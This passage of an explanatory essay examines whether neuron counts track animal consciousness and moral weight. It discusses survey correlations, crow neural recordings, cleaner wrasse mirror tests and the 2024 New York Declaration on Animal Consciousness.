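All these sets of answers correlate strongly with the neuron ratios, even though one values a chicken at a thousandth of a human and another at a fiftieth. Such different answers can all correlate strongly because there are only six animals and their neuron counts differ enormously. Ranking the animals from one to six produced a correlation at least as strong, and total brain size and EQ did about as well as neuron count.

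Some of the neuron figures are doubtful too. Lobsters have no cortex, so their figure is presumably based on their total number of neurons. The cow figure is based on data from antelopes.

People also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Depending on the species, between 14% and 33% of people in the larger survey said one animal was worth as much as one human, while between 18% and 32% said no number of animals would be. The survey shows that people tend to value chimpanzees more than chickens, but they may be responding to intelligence, size or resemblance to humans. Shriver adds that people might rank animals in much the same order by cuteness, which would be a poor reason to give an animal more moral weight.

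### Recordings from crows

Recording from an animal's neurons while it reports what it perceives gives more direct evidence of awareness than counting the neurons. In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020), Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert trained two carrion crows to report whether they had seen a flash. Some flashes were so faint that the birds noticed them only some of the time. After a short delay, the bird saw one colour if it should respond to having seen a flash and another if it should respond to having seen none, so it couldn't prepare its answer during the delay.

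The early activity of neurons in the pallium mostly varied with the brightness of the flash, while their later activity varied with what the bird would report. Nieder told STAT that this convincingly demonstrates sensory awareness, and that comparable evidence exists only for people and macaques.

The later activity might instead represent a decision that the bird had to remember until the signal appeared. A person with blindsight who guesses where a light is must also remember the guess, but reports no experience of the light. Similar activity in people who report seeing something makes it more likely that crows have experiences, but the recordings alone can't establish that they do.

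Herculano-Houzel concluded that the crow study and a second study of bird brains show that intelligence and consciousness are "grounded in connectivity and activity patterns of neurons", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Corvids are more brainiac than birdbrain* (2020). Her commentary also linked the number of pallial neurons to intelligence, according to Freethink's *Crows are self-aware just like us, says new study*. Neither claim implies that neuron number determines awareness. The recordings can't show that it does, because people, macaques and crows all have many pallial neurons. To test this, researchers would need to try the same task with an animal that has only a few million pallial neurons.

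Freethink's headline also overstates the finding. The study tested sensory awareness, not self-awareness, because a crow can report a flash without representing itself as an individual.

Sensory awareness may have existed in the last common ancestor of crows and people, about 320 million years ago, or it may have evolved separately in each line, according to the University of Tübingen's *Tübingen researchers show conscious processes in birds’ brains for the first time*. If the common ancestor had it, many reptiles and small mammals with far fewer neurons than crows may have inherited it too.

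### Cleaner wrasse and the mirror test

Cleaner wrasse are small fish that eat parasites off other fish. They have about 39 million brain cells, perhaps half of which are neurons. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues put a brown mark under the skin of the throat, where the fish could see it only in a mirror. Three of the four fish they tested scraped their throats against the tank after looking in the mirror. The fish didn't do this when the mark was transparent or when there was no mirror.

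Gordon Gallup, who invented the mirror test, was not convinced. The mark looked like a parasite, which cleaner wrasse have strong reasons to notice, and it may have irritated the skin. Irritation alone doesn't explain why the fish scraped only when they could see the mark, but irritation combined with the sight of an apparent parasite might. In 2022 Kohda's team reported that 17 of 18 fish had now passed with brown marks, while none scraped at blue or green ones. This makes the original result more reliable but doesn't answer Gallup's objection, since the test still worked only with marks that looked like parasites.

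A 2023 experiment with photographs was more persuasive. Fish that had learned to use a mirror attacked pictures of strangers but not of themselves. When they saw a picture of themselves with a mark on the throat, six of eight scraped their own throats. They didn't scrape their throats after seeing a marked stranger, so the sight of something like a parasite can't be the whole explanation. More recently, Shumpei Sogawa and colleagues reported that fish marked before they had ever seen a mirror began scraping within hours of seeing one.

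The primatologist Frans de Waal argued in 2019 that self-awareness probably comes in degrees, and that a fish could connect a reflection with its own body without a full concept of itself. This seems the most reasonable interpretation. Still, the cleaner wrasse's mirror test result is hard to reconcile with ranking self-awareness by neuron count. Rhesus macaques usually fail the test without special training, although they have about 85 times as many neurons in the cortex alone as the wrasse has in its whole brain.

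### The New York Declaration

In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness at New York University. About 40 people signed it at first, and several hundred more have signed since. The signatories say there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds. They also see a realistic possibility of it in all other vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. They consider it irresponsible to ignore an animal's welfare when there is such a possibility.

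The signatories don't set a minimum number of neurons. The declaration's background material discusses behaviour and brain activity instead, including the crow recordings, the mirror tests in cleaner wrasse and an experiment in which bumblebees rolled balls without a reward. The signatories include both fruit flies, which have about 140,000 neurons, and octopuses, which have about half a billion, among the animals that may be conscious.

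The number of signatures isn't evidence that any of these animals is conscious, and "realistic possibility" could mean a chance of 5% or 50%. The declaration also doesn't cover how much each animal can feel. A government that accepted it would have reason to consider the welfare of shrimp as well as pigs, but it would still have to decide how many shrimp count as much as one pig.
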